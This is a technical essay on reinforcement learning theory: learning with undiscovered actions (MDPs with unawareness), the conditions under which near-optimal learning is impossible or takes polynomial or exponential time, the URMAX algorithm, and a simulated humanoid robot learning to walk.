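In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm, given unlimited time, converges to optimal play for all LTL goals. Le and others showed in 2024 that one does, by translating the goals into average-reward problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gave a more direct method for reachability goals, to which all LTL goals reduce.

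In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2^k and runs enough simulations to find a policy within 1/2^k of optimal, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k. In the twins with p = 1/1,000, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so once the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best value and the next best, any such policy within that error of optimal must be optimal.

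From some stage on, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies, but the learner cannot determine when it has reached that stage. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, the policy's success rate settled by stage 2 in the median case. On one benchmark, a problem about philosophers sharing forks, the algorithm found a good policy long before it could confirm that the policy was good, because its upper and lower bounds on the best success rate began to converge only around stage 16.

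*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, a form of Q-learning without a discount factor that converges without estimating any transition probabilities. Quasar fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other terminal states at 0. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, it stores about 4,000 value estimates instead of up to 4 million transition estimates. The proof requires that the agent cannot avoid the terminal states forever, which is true of the twins. The expected time until the agent reaches a terminal state then takes the place of the discount factor in ordinary Q-learning. Quasar does not need this time as an input, but the proof guarantees only that its estimates converge eventually. Chang and Bansal consider this close to the best possible guarantee for such goals.

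## Undiscovered actions: when no learner can succeed

The agents described so far know all their actions and only have to learn what each one does. Even in the twins, a learner can try both actions and will eventually see an exit if it keeps trying. Halpern and colleagues studied an agent that knows only some of its actions, suspects that there are others and has to search for them. If the chance of finding a new action falls quickly enough as the search goes on, the agent may never find the best one, however long it searches.

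### The explore action

A Markov decision process with unawareness (MDPU) is an ordinary MDP plus a description of what the agent knows at first and how it can discover more. In each state, the agent is aware of some of the available actions and can play only those. Awareness can differ between states, so a crew may know how to use a net on the poor ground without realising it could use one on the rich ground too.

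Every state also has a special explore action, which never moves the agent to another state. It reveals either a new action in the current state or nothing, and it may bring a reward in each case. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking about the position, which uses up time whether or not a new idea comes up. After discovering an action, the agent still has to learn its effects, as in any MDP.

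Exploring usually means searching a large space of potential actions, of which only a few are useful. For a mathematician looking for a proof, the potential actions are all the texts she could write, and for a video game player they are all combinations of inputs. The MDPU represents this search only by the discovery probability D(j,t), without describing the space itself. D(j,t) is the chance that the t-th explore action in a state finds a new action, given that j remain undiscovered there and the previous t − 1 tries have failed. Halpern and colleagues assume that D never falls as j rises, since more hidden actions should make it easier to find one. For simplicity, they also use the same D in every state.

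### How the odds change during a search

Suppose the power button on a phone is at one of 100 places on the case. Someone who presses each place once has a 1/100 chance of finding it on the first try and, if the earlier tries fail, a 1/99 chance on the second and a certain success on the hundredth. Someone who presses at random and forgets earlier tries has a 1/100 chance every time.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate falling odds with a mathematician who fails to find a proof and comes to believe that there is none, though this does not quite fit their definition, because D(1,t) is conditional on there being something to find. The odds can also fall because the searcher doesn't know how good her method is. Suppose each try succeeds with a fixed probability q, and all values of q between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first. Each failure makes low values more likely. The chance that t tries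 all fail is the average of (1−q)^t, which is 1/(t+1), so D(1,t) is also 1/(t+1). It falls from 1/2 on the first try to 1/101 on the hundredth, but the searcher still succeeds eventually with probability 1.

In an ordinary MDP, an action has the same chance of causing a given transition on every visit to a state. Past failures therefore don't make a new state harder to reach, so unknown states hinder learning less than unknown actions do. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that knows all its actions but not all its states. The agent's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, but the proof assumes that unknown states are probably no more valuable than the average known state.

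### An action that half of all searches miss

The simplest case in which no learner can succeed has one state and two actions. A crew knows one way of fishing, which earns 1 a day. It also knows that exactly one other way exists and earns 3 a day, but not what it is. Exploring earns nothing, and the chance of discovering the other way on try t is D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², which is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third.

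The chance that the first t tries all fail is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(k+1)² for k from 1 to t. Each factor equals k/(k+1) × (k+2)/(k+1), so the product is

(1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) × … × (t/(t+1) × (t+2)/(t+1)).

Each 3/2 cancels with the next 2/3, each 4/3 with the next 3/4, and so on. Only the first and last fractions remain, which gives

chance of t failures = (t+2) / (2(t+1)).

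The chance that the crew still lacks the better method is 54.5 percent after 10 tries, 50.5 percent after 100 and 50.00005 percent after a million. It never falls to one half, whatever the crew does. The crew's expected average reward is therefore at most 2 a day, whereas a crew that knows both methods earns 3 from the first day.

The formula can also be written as 1/2 + 1/(2(t+1)), which is what we get if a coin toss decides at the start whether the crew's way of searching can find the method at all. If it can, each try succeeds with an unknown probability q, uniformly distributed as before. After 100 failures, the probability that the search is hopeless has risen to 99 percent, but no number of failures makes it certain.

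### The general theorem

*MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2016) defines Ψ(T) as the sum of D(1,t) from t = 1 to T. If every D(1,t) is below 1 and Ψ(∞) is finite, then by the impossibility theorem of Halpern and colleagues there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm comes within c of the optimal reward in every compatible MDP. The theorem also requires at least two states, at least one undiscovered action, and a maximum reward R_max greater than what the best policy earns using only known actions, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to gain from exploring.

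The proof first shows that the search may fail forever. Because Ψ(∞) is finite, D(1,t) tends to zero, and because no term equals 1, all the terms lie below some b < 1. The logarithm of 1 − x is a concave function of x, so between 0 and b it lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. This means that 1 − x ≥ (1−b)^(x/b). Multiplying over all tries gives

chance of t failures ≥ (1−b)^(Ψ(t)/b) ≥ (1−b)^(Ψ(∞)/b).

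The last expression, which we call d, is positive and does not depend on t. In the crew's case, b is 1/4 and Ψ(∞) is about 0.645, so d is 0.476, a little below the exact limit of one half.

| Search for one hidden action | D(1,t) | Ψ(∞) | Chance of never finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 places, each tried once | 1/(101−t) | 5.19, search ends at t = 100 | 0 |
| 100 places, tried at random | 1/100 | infinite | 0 |
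| Unknown success rate | 1/(t+1) | infinite | 0 |
| The crew's search | 1/(t+1)² | 0.645 | 1/2 |

The first row shows why every D(1,t) has to be below 1. The last two show that falling odds make learning impossible only if they fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the sum is infinite, the agent finds the action with probability 1, and URMAX, the modified R-max, can learn near-optimal play.

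The second part of the proof constructs an MDP that is consistent with everything the agent knows and in which the hidden action is essential. In one state, s₁, exactly one action is undiscovered, and it keeps the agent in s₁ and earns R_max. In every other state, all the undiscovered actions lead to s₁ and earn R_max. An agent that knew all the actions would go to s₁ and stay there, earning R_max at every step. Let r be the most that an agent can average without the hidden action in s₁. Since the agent misses that action with probability at least d, its expected reward is at most (1−d)R_max + d·r, which falls short of the optimum by c = d(R_max − r). The last lines of the published proof swap the two rewards and give c the wrong sign, but this is easy to correct.

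### Why more knowledge does not help

The theorem holds even for an agent that Halpern and colleagues call *quite knowledgeable*. Besides D and the rewards for exploring, such an agent knows every state, the total number of actions, the maximum reward, and the transition probabilities and rewards of all the actions it is aware of. The agent can tell from the number of actions whether any are missing, and from the maximum reward how much they might be worth, but neither raises the chance that its next attempt to discover one will succeed. The MDP in the proof matches the states, number of actions and maximum reward that the agent knows, so the agent cannot rule it out.

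The total number of actions does not determine how many are hidden in each state. With two or more states, the proof can therefore put a single hidden action in s₁ and use D(1,t). With only one state, all j hidden actions are in that state, so the agent's chance of finding one is D(j,t) until it makes its first discovery. In this case the theorem requires the sum of D(j,t) to be finite, and the product argument also requires each term to be below 1.

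This stricter condition is necessary because D gives the chance of finding some new action, not a particular one. If the agent always discovered the best action first, it would need only one success at the better odds. If it discovers the actions in random order, the best one comes last with probability 1/j, and the agent then has to find it at odds of D(1,t). It therefore misses the best action with probability at least d/j, so a finite Ψ(∞) again makes near-optimal play impossible.

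Halpern and colleagues also state that their impossibility result holds for an agent that knows how many actions each state has, but their proof doesn't cover this. If the agent knows that every state has two hidden actions, it can rule out the MDP in the proof, and the result then depends on the order in which it discovers the actions, as in the one-state case.

Knowing the number of actions can help if D falls as the number of hidden actions rises. Halpern and colleagues give an example with one state and i actions, worth 1, 2, …, i, none of which the agent knows at first. Here D(j,t) = 1/(t+j), and the chance of t failures in a row is j/(t+j). If the agent knows that there are at most 10 actions, it can stop after 190 failures in a row, because the chance of such a run with any action left is at most 5 percent. Without an upper limit, it can never safely stop. For example, 1,710 actions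 might be left after 190 failures, and the chance of such a run would then be 90 percent.

They conclude that an agent without this knowledge cannot learn to play near-optimally. This is too strong under their own definition, which lets the time by which the agent must succeed depend on the MDP. The agent can explore on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise play the best action it knows. It then finds every action with probability 1, while the fraction of time it spends exploring shrinks to zero. It cannot know when it has found them all, but the definition does not require that.

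### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The published proof lets s₁ be any state, but some choices do not work. Suppose a boat carries cargo between two ports, x and y. The crew's known actions earn 3 on each trip from x to y and nothing on the way back, for an average of 1.5 per trip. The maximum reward is 3, and two actions remain undiscovered.

If s₁ is x, the hidden action there earns 3 and keeps the boat at x. Either hidden action at y also earns 3 and takes the boat to x. Once the crew finds one of these, it earns 3 in both directions and never needs the hidden action at x. If D(2,t) is always 1/4, the crew is certain to find one eventually, even if D(1,t) is 1/(t+1)². The proof's claim that the agent must earn less without the hidden action in s₁ is then false.

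The problem arises only if at least two actions remain undiscovered and the chance of finding one of them stays much higher than it would be if only one were hidden. If only one were undiscovered, the crew might miss it in both ports. The same is true if there are two and the crew finds them independently, because D(2,t) is then at most twice D(1,t) and both sums are finite.

Neither version of the paper addresses this gap, but a better choice of s₁ closes it. Let L be the set of states from which the agent's highest possible long-run average reward with known actions is lowest. No known action leads out of L, because an agent that took it could average more than this minimum. If every state in L had a known action with an expected reward of R_max, the agent could average R_max by always playing these actions, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. So at least one state in L has no such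 action, and this state can serve as s₁.

Suppose the agent starts in s₁ and never finds the hidden action there. If it keeps returning to s₁, it earns less than R_max on average each time it leaves. If it stops returning, it can no longer use newly discovered actions, which all lead back to s₁, and known actions alone average less than R_max everywhere in L. Exploring forever also earns less than R_max. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so even the best one available without the hidden action averages less than R_max by a fixed amount.

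In the shipping example, both ports belong to L, but only y has no known action that earns 3. With s₁ = y, a crew that misses the hidden action at y earns nothing each time it leaves y, and averages at most 1.5. If it misses the action with probability one half, its expected average is at most 2.25, while the optimum is 3, so the theorem holds in this example.

### Where the discovery probability comes from

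The theorem takes D as given, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as the agent's own subjective probability, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that estimate. If a crew assumes a success probability of 1/(t+1)² but each try actually has a 1 in 100 chance, it will find the better method as long as it keeps exploring.

D also depends on how the agent searches. Halpern and colleagues mention a proof that P ≠ NP as an example of an action that an agent might never find. But if the agent knows that a proof exists and can check any text, it is certain to find the proof by going through all texts in order of length. For a proof of 1,000 characters in a 27-character alphabet, it could have to check about 10^1431 texts, which is hopeless in practice but not impossible in the theorem's sense. An agent in an MDPU can't switch to this method, because it has only one explore action with fixed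 odds.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the sum is also infinite if the agent tests actions at random from a finite, well-understood set. The robot that Rong and colleagues simulated had about 282 billion potential actions, each a sequence of four postures lasting about half a second. If only one were useful, random testing would eventually find it, but would take about 3,000 years to have an even chance of doing so. Useful actions were much more common, and the robot found 89 in a 24-hour run.

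*Learning under unawareness* (Grant, Meneghel and Tourky, 2022) studies how an agent's beliefs develop as it becomes aware of more actions and consequences. It does not model how the agent discovers new actions, and it allows some actions to remain unknown forever.

In *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Lin and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose chance of discovering an action changes with training. It generates strings of bytes, which a decoder turns into numbers, lists or other values, and the environment executes the ones it accepts. At first, every byte is equally likely to take any of 256 values, so the one-byte command for moving forward in a maze comes up about once in 256 tries. Rewards and rejections then change these probabilities. In a grid world that accepted about 1 percent of the strings during training, the trained agents reached the goal in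 50 of 60 test episodes.

Training can also narrow a search. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews studies in which reinforcement learning made language models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find unusual solutions over many attempts. If the probability of trying something new fell fast enough during training, the sum of these probabilities over all attempts could be finite, even though it would have been infinite without training.

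### Accidents and hints

Because exploring never changes the state, an agent in an MDPU can try as often as it likes from the same place. The agents built by Hou and colleagues could do much the same, since a rejected string left them where they were. But a real robot may fall over or break while exploring. If each try has a 1 percent chance of finding the action and a 2 percent chance of wrecking the robot, the robot finds the action before it breaks only one time in three. A search can therefore fail even when the discovery probabilities would sum to infinity over endless tries.

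An agent may also benefit from an action it is unaware of. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) gives the example of an agent that leans on a button without realising that the button is part of its task.

D(j,t) does not account for hints the agent could draw from what it already knows. Rong and colleagues gave their robot one such hint, that if a movement is useful, its mirror image probably is too. They represent a teacher or expert by assuming that D(1,t) never falls below a constant β > 0. The sum of D(1,t) over t is then infinite, so the theorem no longer applies. In the closest comparison of 24-hour runs, the robot found 180 useful actions with several hints and 131 without them. But they ran each version only once, and the version with hints also used finer positions for the ankle joints. Bad hints made the robot do worse than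 it did without hints.

Innes and Lascarides rely on an expert who knows the true MDP and names a better action when the agent performs badly enough. They prove that the agent's long-run loss falls to the level the expert tolerates, even if the agent initially lacks essential actions. In one experiment, a robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. A tolerant expert never told the robot about the umbrella because the robot was already doing well enough without one. Such an expert makes learning possible only because someone has already discovered the missing actions.

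### Search or learning?

One might object that the theorem is about search rather than learning, since the crew in the one-state example knows exactly what the hidden method earns and has nothing to estimate. The theorem might also seem to assume the impossibility it proves, because if every D(1,t) is below 1, a finite sum is equivalent to a positive chance that the search never succeeds.

Research on bandits with an unlimited number of slot machines separates the effort of finding a good option from the effort of recognising it. In a simple version, a gambler draws coins from a large bag in which a share p of the coins have a probability of heads that is higher than the rest by Δ. *Bandits with many optimal arms* (2021) cites a result that, if the gambler knows p, about log(1/δ)/(pΔ²) tosses are enough to find one of the better coins, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With p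 = 0.01, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 30,000 tosses, ignoring constant factors. The factor 1/p comes from finding a good coin, and 1/Δ² comes from recognising it. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (2018) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for more general collections of machines, which also grow as good machines become rarer. In both cases each new draw has the same chance of being good, so the search always ends, whereas in an MDPU the chance of success can fall with every failure.

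The objection correctly identifies the source of the impossibility, which would remain even if the agent had unlimited computing power and learned each action's effects from a single try. But the proof also shows that whenever a higher reward is possible than the known actions can earn, the agent may need a single hidden action that no amount of other knowledge can replace. Halpern and colleagues advise having engineers design a robot's actions if automatic discovery would take exponential time, and the same advice applies if discovery may never succeed.

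## Undiscovered actions: when learning takes polynomial or exponential time

If Ψ(∞) is infinite, an agent that keeps exploring finds a hidden action with probability 1, but this may take longer than any agent could last. Halpern and colleagues proved that the time needed depends on how fast Ψ(T) grows with the number of tries. Learning can be done in polynomial time if Ψ(T) grows in proportion to ln T, but takes exponential time if it grows in proportion to ln ln T.

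### How long the agent has to search

Suppose that D(1,t) never exceeds some c < 1. The inequality behind the impossibility theorem, 1 − x ≥ (1−c)^(x/c), holds for every x between 0 and c. Multiplying it over the first T tries, with one action left to find, gives

chance of T failures ≥ (1−c)^(Ψ(T)/c).

An agent that wants to find the action with probability at least 1 − δ has to bring this chance down to δ, which is possible only if

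Ψ(T) ≥ c·ln(δ) / ln(1−c).

Both logarithms are negative, so the right-hand side is positive. It equals 0.95 × ln(1/δ) for c = 0.1 and 0.72 × ln(1/δ) for c = 0.5.

In the other direction, the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) implies that the chance of T failures is at most e^(−Ψ(T)), so the agent has searched enough once Ψ(T) reaches ln(1/δ). For D(1,t) = 1/(t+1) and δ = 0.01, the first condition requires at least 41 tries, the second guarantees that 152 are enough, and the exact number needed is 99.

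Halpern and colleagues turn the first condition into a lower bound on learning by using the same MDP as in their impossibility proof, where the agent needs a single hidden action in the state s₁. (The choice of s₁ needs the same repair here.) An agent that knew every action would earn the maximum reward from its first step, so the mixing time is 1. The numbers of states and actions are also fixed. For a given ε, the deadline f(T, |S|, |A|, 1/ε, 1/δ) can therefore grow only with 1/δ, and no polynomial deadline is long enough if the search takes exponentially long in 1/δ. Like the impossibility theorem, the bound holds even for a quite knowledgeable agent, and with only one state it uses the sum of D(j,t) instead of Ψ.

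### URMAX

R-max assumes the maximum reward for anything the agent has not tried often enough. URMAX adapts it to agents with undiscovered actions. Suppose for now that the agent knows upper bounds on the number of states (N), the number of actions (k), the reward (R_max) and the mixing time (T). The algorithm is then essentially as follows.

```
URMAX(N, k, Rmax, T, ε, δ)

K1 := max( ⌈4N·T·Rmax/ε⌉³ , ⌈8·ln³(8Nk/δ)⌉ ) + 1
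K0 := the least M with Ψ(M) ≥ ln(4N/δ)

run R-max with this K1, treating "explore" as one more action
in every state, with these changes:
    "explore" becomes known in a state after K0 tries there
    once it is known, its reward in the model becomes −∞
    stop if there turn out to be more than N states, more than
        k actions or a reward above Rmax
```

In the crew's first model, exploring on either fishing ground earns the maximum reward, as does every other untried action. The crew therefore explores on each ground it visits until it has done so K0 times there. The reward for exploring there then becomes −∞, so the crew never does it again.

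K0 has to be large enough that a state is unlikely to hold a hidden action after that many failures. If j actions remain in the state, the chance of K0 failures is the product of the factors 1 − D(j,t). Because D never falls as j rises, this is at most the product of the factors 1 − D(1,t), so the agent can plan for the hardest case, with only one action left. By the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x), that product is at most

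e^(−Ψ(K0)) ≤ e^(−ln(4N/δ)) = δ/(4N).

Over N states, the chance of stopping too early adds up to at most δ/4.

This argument covers the discovery of only one new action per state, but the correctness proof uses it for all new actions. Restarting the count after every discovery and using ln(4Nk/δ) in the definition of K0 can close this gap. Each state then needs at most about k × K0 tries, which matches what Halpern and colleagues allow elsewhere in the algorithm.

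The rest of the proof follows the one for R-max. If the agent has found all the actions, then with probability at least 1 − δ/4, all its estimated transition probabilities are within ε/(4N·T·R_max) of the true values. With the same probability, the states it has not learned about have so little effect that the resulting policy is within 2ε of the benchmark.

For the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions, T = 20, R_max = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, K1 is again about 5 × 10¹¹. K0 is 67 if D(1,t) is always 0.1, and 1,220 if D(1,t) is 1/(t+1). Finding an action then takes far fewer tries than learning its effects, at least with R-max's very loose sample count.

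### Growing guesses

An agent that does not know N, k, R_max or T can guess them and raise its guesses each round, as Kearns and Singh's learner does for T. It starts by setting N and k to the numbers of states and actions it is aware of, and R_max and T to 1. If a run of URMAX does not contradict the guesses, the agent follows the resulting policy for a while before raising all four by one.

The agent can never stop, because it has no way of confirming that its guesses are high enough. Suppose the true values are all 100. The policy from the round with those values is probably near-optimal, but the agent goes on to try 101, and it may earn very little while it learns again. It therefore has to follow each policy long enough that the next round's losses hardly lower the average. Halpern and colleagues set this period at K2 + K3 steps, where

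K2 = 2 × (Nk × max(K1(T+1), K0))^(3/2) × R_max/ε

and K3 is a polynomial in R_max, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). The product Nk × max(K1(T+1), K0) roughly measures how many tries the next round needs, so raising it to the power 3/2 makes the profitable period much longer than the unprofitable one.

They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the benchmark in time polynomial in |S|, |A|, the mixing time, 1/ε and K0, and stays there. Their statement leaves out R_max, but the time also depends on R_max because the agent needs about R_max rounds to guess it. Rong and colleagues include it when they restate the result.

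Because the guesses rise together, a long mixing time also makes the search longer. If the MDP has two states and a mixing time of 1,000, the guess for N has passed 1,000 by the time the guess for T is right, so the agent calculates K0 as if there were that many states. This does little harm when K0 grows polynomially with N, but can do great harm when K0 grows exponentially.

### What the growth of Ψ implies

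If Ψ(T) is m₁·ln(T) + m₂ for constants m₁ > 0 and m₂, solving Ψ(K0) = ln(4N/δ) gives

K0 = e^(−m₂/m₁) × (4N/δ)^(1/m₁).

This is polynomial in N and 1/δ, but the degree depends on m₁. The search grows linearly with 1/δ if m₁ is 1, and with the tenth power of 1/δ if m₁ is 0.1.

Suppose instead that Ψ(T) is only m₁·ln(ln(T) + 1) + m₂. Solving for K0 then means inverting two logarithms, so K0 is an exponential function of (4N/δ)^(1/m₁). The lower bound has the same form, with different constants, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time.

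Logarithmic growth is also necessary for learning in polynomial time. If an agent can bring its failure probability down to δ within T = a(1/δ)^b tries for every δ, the lower bound requires Ψ(T) to be at least a constant times ln(1/δ). Since ln(1/δ) = (ln T − ln a)/b, Ψ(T) must grow at least in proportion to ln T. Rong and colleagues state that an agent can learn to play near-optimally in polynomial time if and only if Ψ(T) ≥ m₁·ln(T) + m₂ for some constants m₁ > 0 and m₂.

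Some searches fall between the two cases. Suppose that Ψ(T) grows like √(ln T), which is slower than any multiple of ln T but faster than any multiple of ln ln T. Setting √(ln K0) equal to ln(4N/δ) gives

K0 = (4N/δ)^(ln(4N/δ)).

The exponent is a logarithm, so the time is quasi-polynomial. For example, if the chance of t failures is e^(−√ln(t+1)), then D(1,t) = 1 − e^(√ln(t) − √ln(t+1)).

The table gives the number of explore actions needed to find a single hidden action with probability 1 − δ.

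| D(1,t) | Growth of Ψ(T) | Tries for δ = 0.1 | Tries for δ = 0.01 | Time as 1/δ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | T | 22 | 44 | logarithmic |
| 1/(t+1) | ln T | 9 | 99 | polynomial |
| 1 − e^(√ln(t) − √ln(t+1)) | √(ln T) | 200 | 1.6 billion | quasi-polynomial |
| ln(1+1/t) / (1+ln(1+t)) | ln ln T | about 8,100 | about 10⁴³ | exponential |
| 1/(t+1)² | stays below 0.65 | never | never | no bound |

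In the fourth row, the chance of t failures is 1/(1 + ln(1+t)). It falls to 0.1 when ln(1+t) reaches 9. It falls to 0.01 when ln(1+t) reaches 99, after about 10⁴³ tries. At a million tries a second, that would take about 3 × 10²⁹ years.

An agent could hardly use its experience to distinguish the searches in the third and fourth rows. On the hundredth try, the chance of success is 0.23 percent in the third row and 0.18 percent in the fourth, but at δ = 0.01 the search in the fourth row takes about 10³⁴ times as long.

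The exponential time in the fourth row comes from requiring a low chance of failure. A crew that has one hidden method to find and accepts a 10 percent chance of missing it needs only 8,100 tries. But if ten states each hide an action that the agent needs, and it searches each state separately, the chance of failure in each state has to be about 1 percent to keep the overall chance at 10 percent. That takes about 10⁴¹ tries per state, so the time also grows exponentially with the number of states.

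Constant factors that hardly matter elsewhere can greatly increase the number of tries here. URMAX allots only a quarter of the total failure probability δ to the search. For one state and δ = 0.1, the search must therefore continue until its chance of failure is at most 1/40, which takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ tries, compared with about 8,100 for a chance of 1/10.

Learning can take even longer than exponential time. If Ψ(T) grows like ln ln ln T, the sum is still infinite and URMAX still learns, but it takes time doubly exponential in 1/δ.

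### Why the odds might fall this slowly or this fast

The example of the searcher whose tries succeed with a fixed but unknown probability q helps explain these growth rates. If q is much smaller than 1/t, t tries will probably all fail. The chance of t failures is therefore roughly the probability the agent initially assigns to values of q much smaller than 1/t.

If all values of q are equally likely, the probability that q is below one in a million is one in a million. Very poor search methods are so unlikely that the agent rarely has to search for long, and the required time is polynomial. The odds in the fourth row of the table imply a probability of about 7 percent that q is below one in a million. The probability of still lower values falls so slowly that an agent demanding 99 percent confidence has to allow for a q as low as about 10⁻⁴³. In the fifth row, the agent assigns probability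 one half to q being exactly zero.

Whether an agent can learn in polynomial time therefore depends on its beliefs about very small success rates. Few robot designers would have good evidence about whether a rate of one in a million is more likely than one in a billion, and no short run of tests would provide it.

### Why repetition does not help

If the crew could restart the search with fresh odds after each failed try, it would need few tries to reach high confidence. In the search that takes exponential time, the first try succeeds with probability 0.41, so 9 separate first tries would be enough for 99 percent confidence, instead of 10⁴³ tries in a row. In the search that can never reach this confidence without restarts, the first try succeeds with probability 1/4, so 17 separate first tries would be enough.

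But an agent in an MDPU makes a single search in each state, and a reset does not restore its odds of discovering an action. If the crew has failed a thousand times because it searches poorly, it will search just as poorly after returning to harbour.

The first crew's failures might not lower the odds for a second crew with a different method, provided that the two crews' success did not depend on the same things. Switching methods would help a single crew for the same reason. An MDPU has no action for either option, since it gives the agent one explore action per state. If the agent had a supply of independent methods, its discovery probabilities would not fall as assumed in the table.

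### Robots with continuous movements

Rong and colleagues applied this theory to robots, whose possible movements form a continuous range. They describe an action as a path of target positions for the robot's joints over a short time. A programmer has to divide positions and time into finitely many values, but usually doesn't know how fine the division should be. If the division is too coarse, even the best available policy may be poor, and if it is too fine, the number of potential actions becomes unmanageable.

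Each level of detail gives its own MDPU. The potential actions at a level are all the sequences of postures it allows, and the actions to discover are the few that move the robot without destroying it or making it lose control. If the rewards and transition probabilities of the continuous problem vary smoothly, the best policy at some level comes within α/2 of the best possible reward. The agent doesn't know which level this is, so it alternates between levels, running URMAX at level 1 with its parameters set to 1, then at level 2 with the same settings and at level 1 with its parameters set to 2, and so on.

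The first of their two guarantees covers an agent that tests every potential action. Such an agent learns an α-optimal policy for the continuous problem in time polynomial in the numbers of potential actions and states at the required level and in the other usual quantities. The guarantee holds for any number of levels, but the number of potential actions grows exponentially with the number of postures in a sequence. The robot has 729 possible postures, which give 282 billion four-posture sequences, and adding a fifth posture would multiply the number of sequences by 729. Even testing each four-posture sequence once would take about 4,400 years.

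Testing actions at random has the same difficulty. D(1,t) is then constant, so Ψ(T) grows in proportion to T and the problem counts as polynomial under the criterion. Halpern and colleagues concluded on these grounds that an agent can learn to fly a helicopter near-optimally in polynomial time. But with one useful action left to find among 282 billion, 1,460 states and δ = 0.05, K0 is 3.3 × 10¹² tries per state, or about 52,000 years. The time is polynomial only if the potential actions count as part of the problem's size or the tiny discovery probability is treated as a constant.

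The second guarantee covers an agent whose teacher keeps D(1,t) at or above β at every level. Since Ψ(T) is then at least βT, the agent needs no more than about ln(4N/δ)/β tries per state. The learning time becomes polynomial in 1/β and the number of useful actions, and no longer depends on the number of potential actions. With β = 1/1,000 and the same N and δ, K0 is about 11,700, which the robot could complete in 1.6 hours.

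The saving comes entirely from β, and the theorem does not cover how a teacher could provide it. Rong and colleagues cite Abbeel and Ng (2005), in which a teacher demonstrates how to fly a helicopter, and derive a value of β from that work's assumptions. That value depends on the numbers of states and actions, so it might not stay constant as the division becomes finer.

### A humanoid learns to walk

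Rong and colleagues simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot about 45 centimetres tall with 20 joint motors. It had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, 5 metres away, and any way of getting there without falling counted as walking. Its reward for each action was the distance it gained from the centre.

To keep the problem manageable, they varied only six leg and ankle joints. Each joint had two possible positions at level 2 and three at level 3. Without hints, the robot tested four-posture sequences at random.

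In a third version, the robot had advice from a human expert. It still had the hint about mirror images, but it could also already stand up from sitting and had a sequence of directions for some joints that resembled human walking. The expert also recommended ten positions for each ankle instead of two, because balance depends heavily on the ankle's exact angle. This made the space of possible actions 23 times as large as at level 3.

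Rong and colleagues ran each version once, for 24 hours.

| | Level 2, no hints | Level 3, no hints | Level 2, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential actions | 16.8 million | 282 billion | 6.55 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average reward, metres per action | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| The same as a speed, at 0.496 seconds per action | 0.088 m/s | 0.136 m/s | 0.169 m/s |

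Across the three runs, the robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. The best of them went backwards.

The paper gives its best speed as 0.084 metres per second, but its table gives 0.0837 metres per action, and an action lasts about half a second. If the table is right, the robot moved at about 0.17 metres per second, twice the stated speed. The text may have reported the reward per action as a speed. The new gait therefore reached either a quarter or half of 0.341 metres per second, the best walking speed that Rong and colleagues cite for this robot. The table and the text also differ on the length of each posture, 124 or 128 milliseconds, but this difference is too small to explain the factor of two.

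They compared URMAX with two simpler methods. A robot that tried random sequences of actions found no stable gait in 24 hours and got at most 0.342 metres before falling. A robot that searched for useful actions and repeated each one found a single stable gait, which moved it at 0.0058 metres per second, so it would take over 14 minutes to reach the edge. Since the second method also discovers useful actions, URMAX's advantage probably came largely from learning how to combine different ones.

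With only one run per version, it is impossible to measure how much the results vary by chance. The best speed is especially uncertain, because it can depend on one lucky discovery. The counts of useful actions are somewhat more informative. If discoveries were independent, a count near 100 would typically vary by about 10 between runs, so the difference between 131 and 89 would be fairly large. But discoveries depend on where the robot is and what it already knows, so the counts may vary more. Rong and colleagues write that the number of useful actions rose with the level of detail, but their table shows that it fell from 131 to 89.

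The runs were also much too short to test the theorems. If the simulation ran in real time, the robot could perform at most about 174,000 actions in a day. Even if it had spent all of them on testing, finding 89 useful ones at level 3 would suggest that about one potential action in 2,000 is useful, or some 140 million useful actions. The guarantee requires the robot to find nearly all of these and learn their effects. For a problem with 1,460 states, K1 would be at least 2 × 10¹¹ tries per action, even if T·R_max/ε were only 1. The experiment shows that a robot can discover workable gaits this way, but it provides no evidence about how close they are to optimal.

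### Later work on unknown and changing actions

A close parallel to the Ψ criterion has since appeared in *Bandits with Dynamic Arm-acquisition Costs* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021), where a gambler can add new slot machines at any time. There are two kinds of machine, and a new one drawn at time t is of the better kind with probability α(t), which may fall over time. When α(t) does not depend on the gambler's choices, regret can grow more slowly than the number of plays only if the sum of α(t) is infinite. If the sum is finite, there is a positive chance that no machine of the better kind ever turns up.

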